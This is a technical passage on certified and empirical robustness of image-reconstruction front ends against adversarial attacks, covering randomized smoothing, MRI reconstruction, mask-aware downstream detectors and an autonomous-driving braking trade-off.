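A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Covering it at the same noise level would require a p of about 0.99975. Confirming that with 99.9% confidence would take roughly 27,000 runs that all agreed, compared with about 690 for p = 0.99. Li and colleagues describe the sampling time as a serious obstacle to using this method. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, and the denoiser has to recover the object from the noisy image.

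Patch attacks are far outside the guarantee, because changing every value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour patch by half the brightness range gives an ℓ2 size of about 28. PatchCleanser's masking suits these attacks better.

The bound applies to any function of the noisy input, so in principle it could cover a front end that fills holes. The system would have to add the noise before the mask network runs, so that the mask, the fill and the final decision all vary with the noise. The guarantee would then cover small changes to the pedestrian's visible shoe, including changes meant to make the mask network hide it. It would certify only that the decision stays the same, so if the front end normally fills the painted area with empty road, smoothing could certify that mistake.

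For MRI, Saberi and colleagues averaged 50 reconstructions of the same scan, each with different added noise. At the best noise level, this raised PSNR under attack from 16.30 to 30.71 dB but heavily blurred the images. They did not compute a guarantee of robustness. SMUG, a network retrained with smoothing inside each of its steps, scored 28.22 dB, which fell to 21.86 dB when the attack was twice as strong.

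### Telling the downstream model what is missing

A system can also accept that some fills will be wrong and limit the harm they do. The front end can pass on its mask M and an uncertainty map u along with the completed image, so the full system becomes

f(R(y, M), M, u)

A detector trained with these extra inputs could learn to give less weight to an empty road inside the mask than to one the camera recorded. Passing on the mask takes almost no computation, since the front end already has it.

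In the earlier control example, braking is worth 8, and driving on is worth 10 if the road is empty and −100 if it isn't. If q is the probability of a pedestrian behind the paint, driving on is worth 10 − 110q on average, so the car should brake whenever q is above about 1.8%. If the front end shows an empty road in 95% of its fills, a controller that receives only one fill will usually drive on. A controller that receives q = 5% will brake, because driving on is then worth only 4.5 on average.

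Estimating q from samples is harder, because a handful of fills may all show an empty road. It takes 59 fills to have a 95% chance of seeing the pedestrian at least once. Choudhry and Das measured 8.6 seconds for one Stable Diffusion fill, so 59 fills would take more than eight minutes. An attacker who can steer the fills can also lower q.

A rule based on the mask avoids both problems. The car could treat every masked area in its path as possibly occupied until another sensor shows that it is clear. An attacker could no longer hide the pedestrian by steering the fill, but could still do so by making the mask network miss the paint. A little paint in the right place would also be enough to stop the car. The rule therefore exchanges a hidden collision risk for visible interruptions, and it needs a cautious action that is itself safe, which sudden braking on a motorway may not be.

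No published study appears to have passed a reconstruction's mask or uncertainty to a downstream model and then attacked the whole system adaptively. The closest evidence is from control research, in Sun and Zheng's worst-case controller and the traffic simulations where a fixed timetable sometimes outperformed learned recovery. The sensor losses in those simulations were random, so the results show that a fallback can help, but not how well it would work against an attacker who tries to trigger or suppress it.

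A proper test would give the attacker two separate goals. The first is to hide the pedestrian while keeping the reported uncertainty low and the mask small. The second is to trigger the cautious action as often as possible on an empty road. The tester would report missed pedestrians and needless stops separately, because a combined score could obscure the fact that a system is safe only because it rarely moves.
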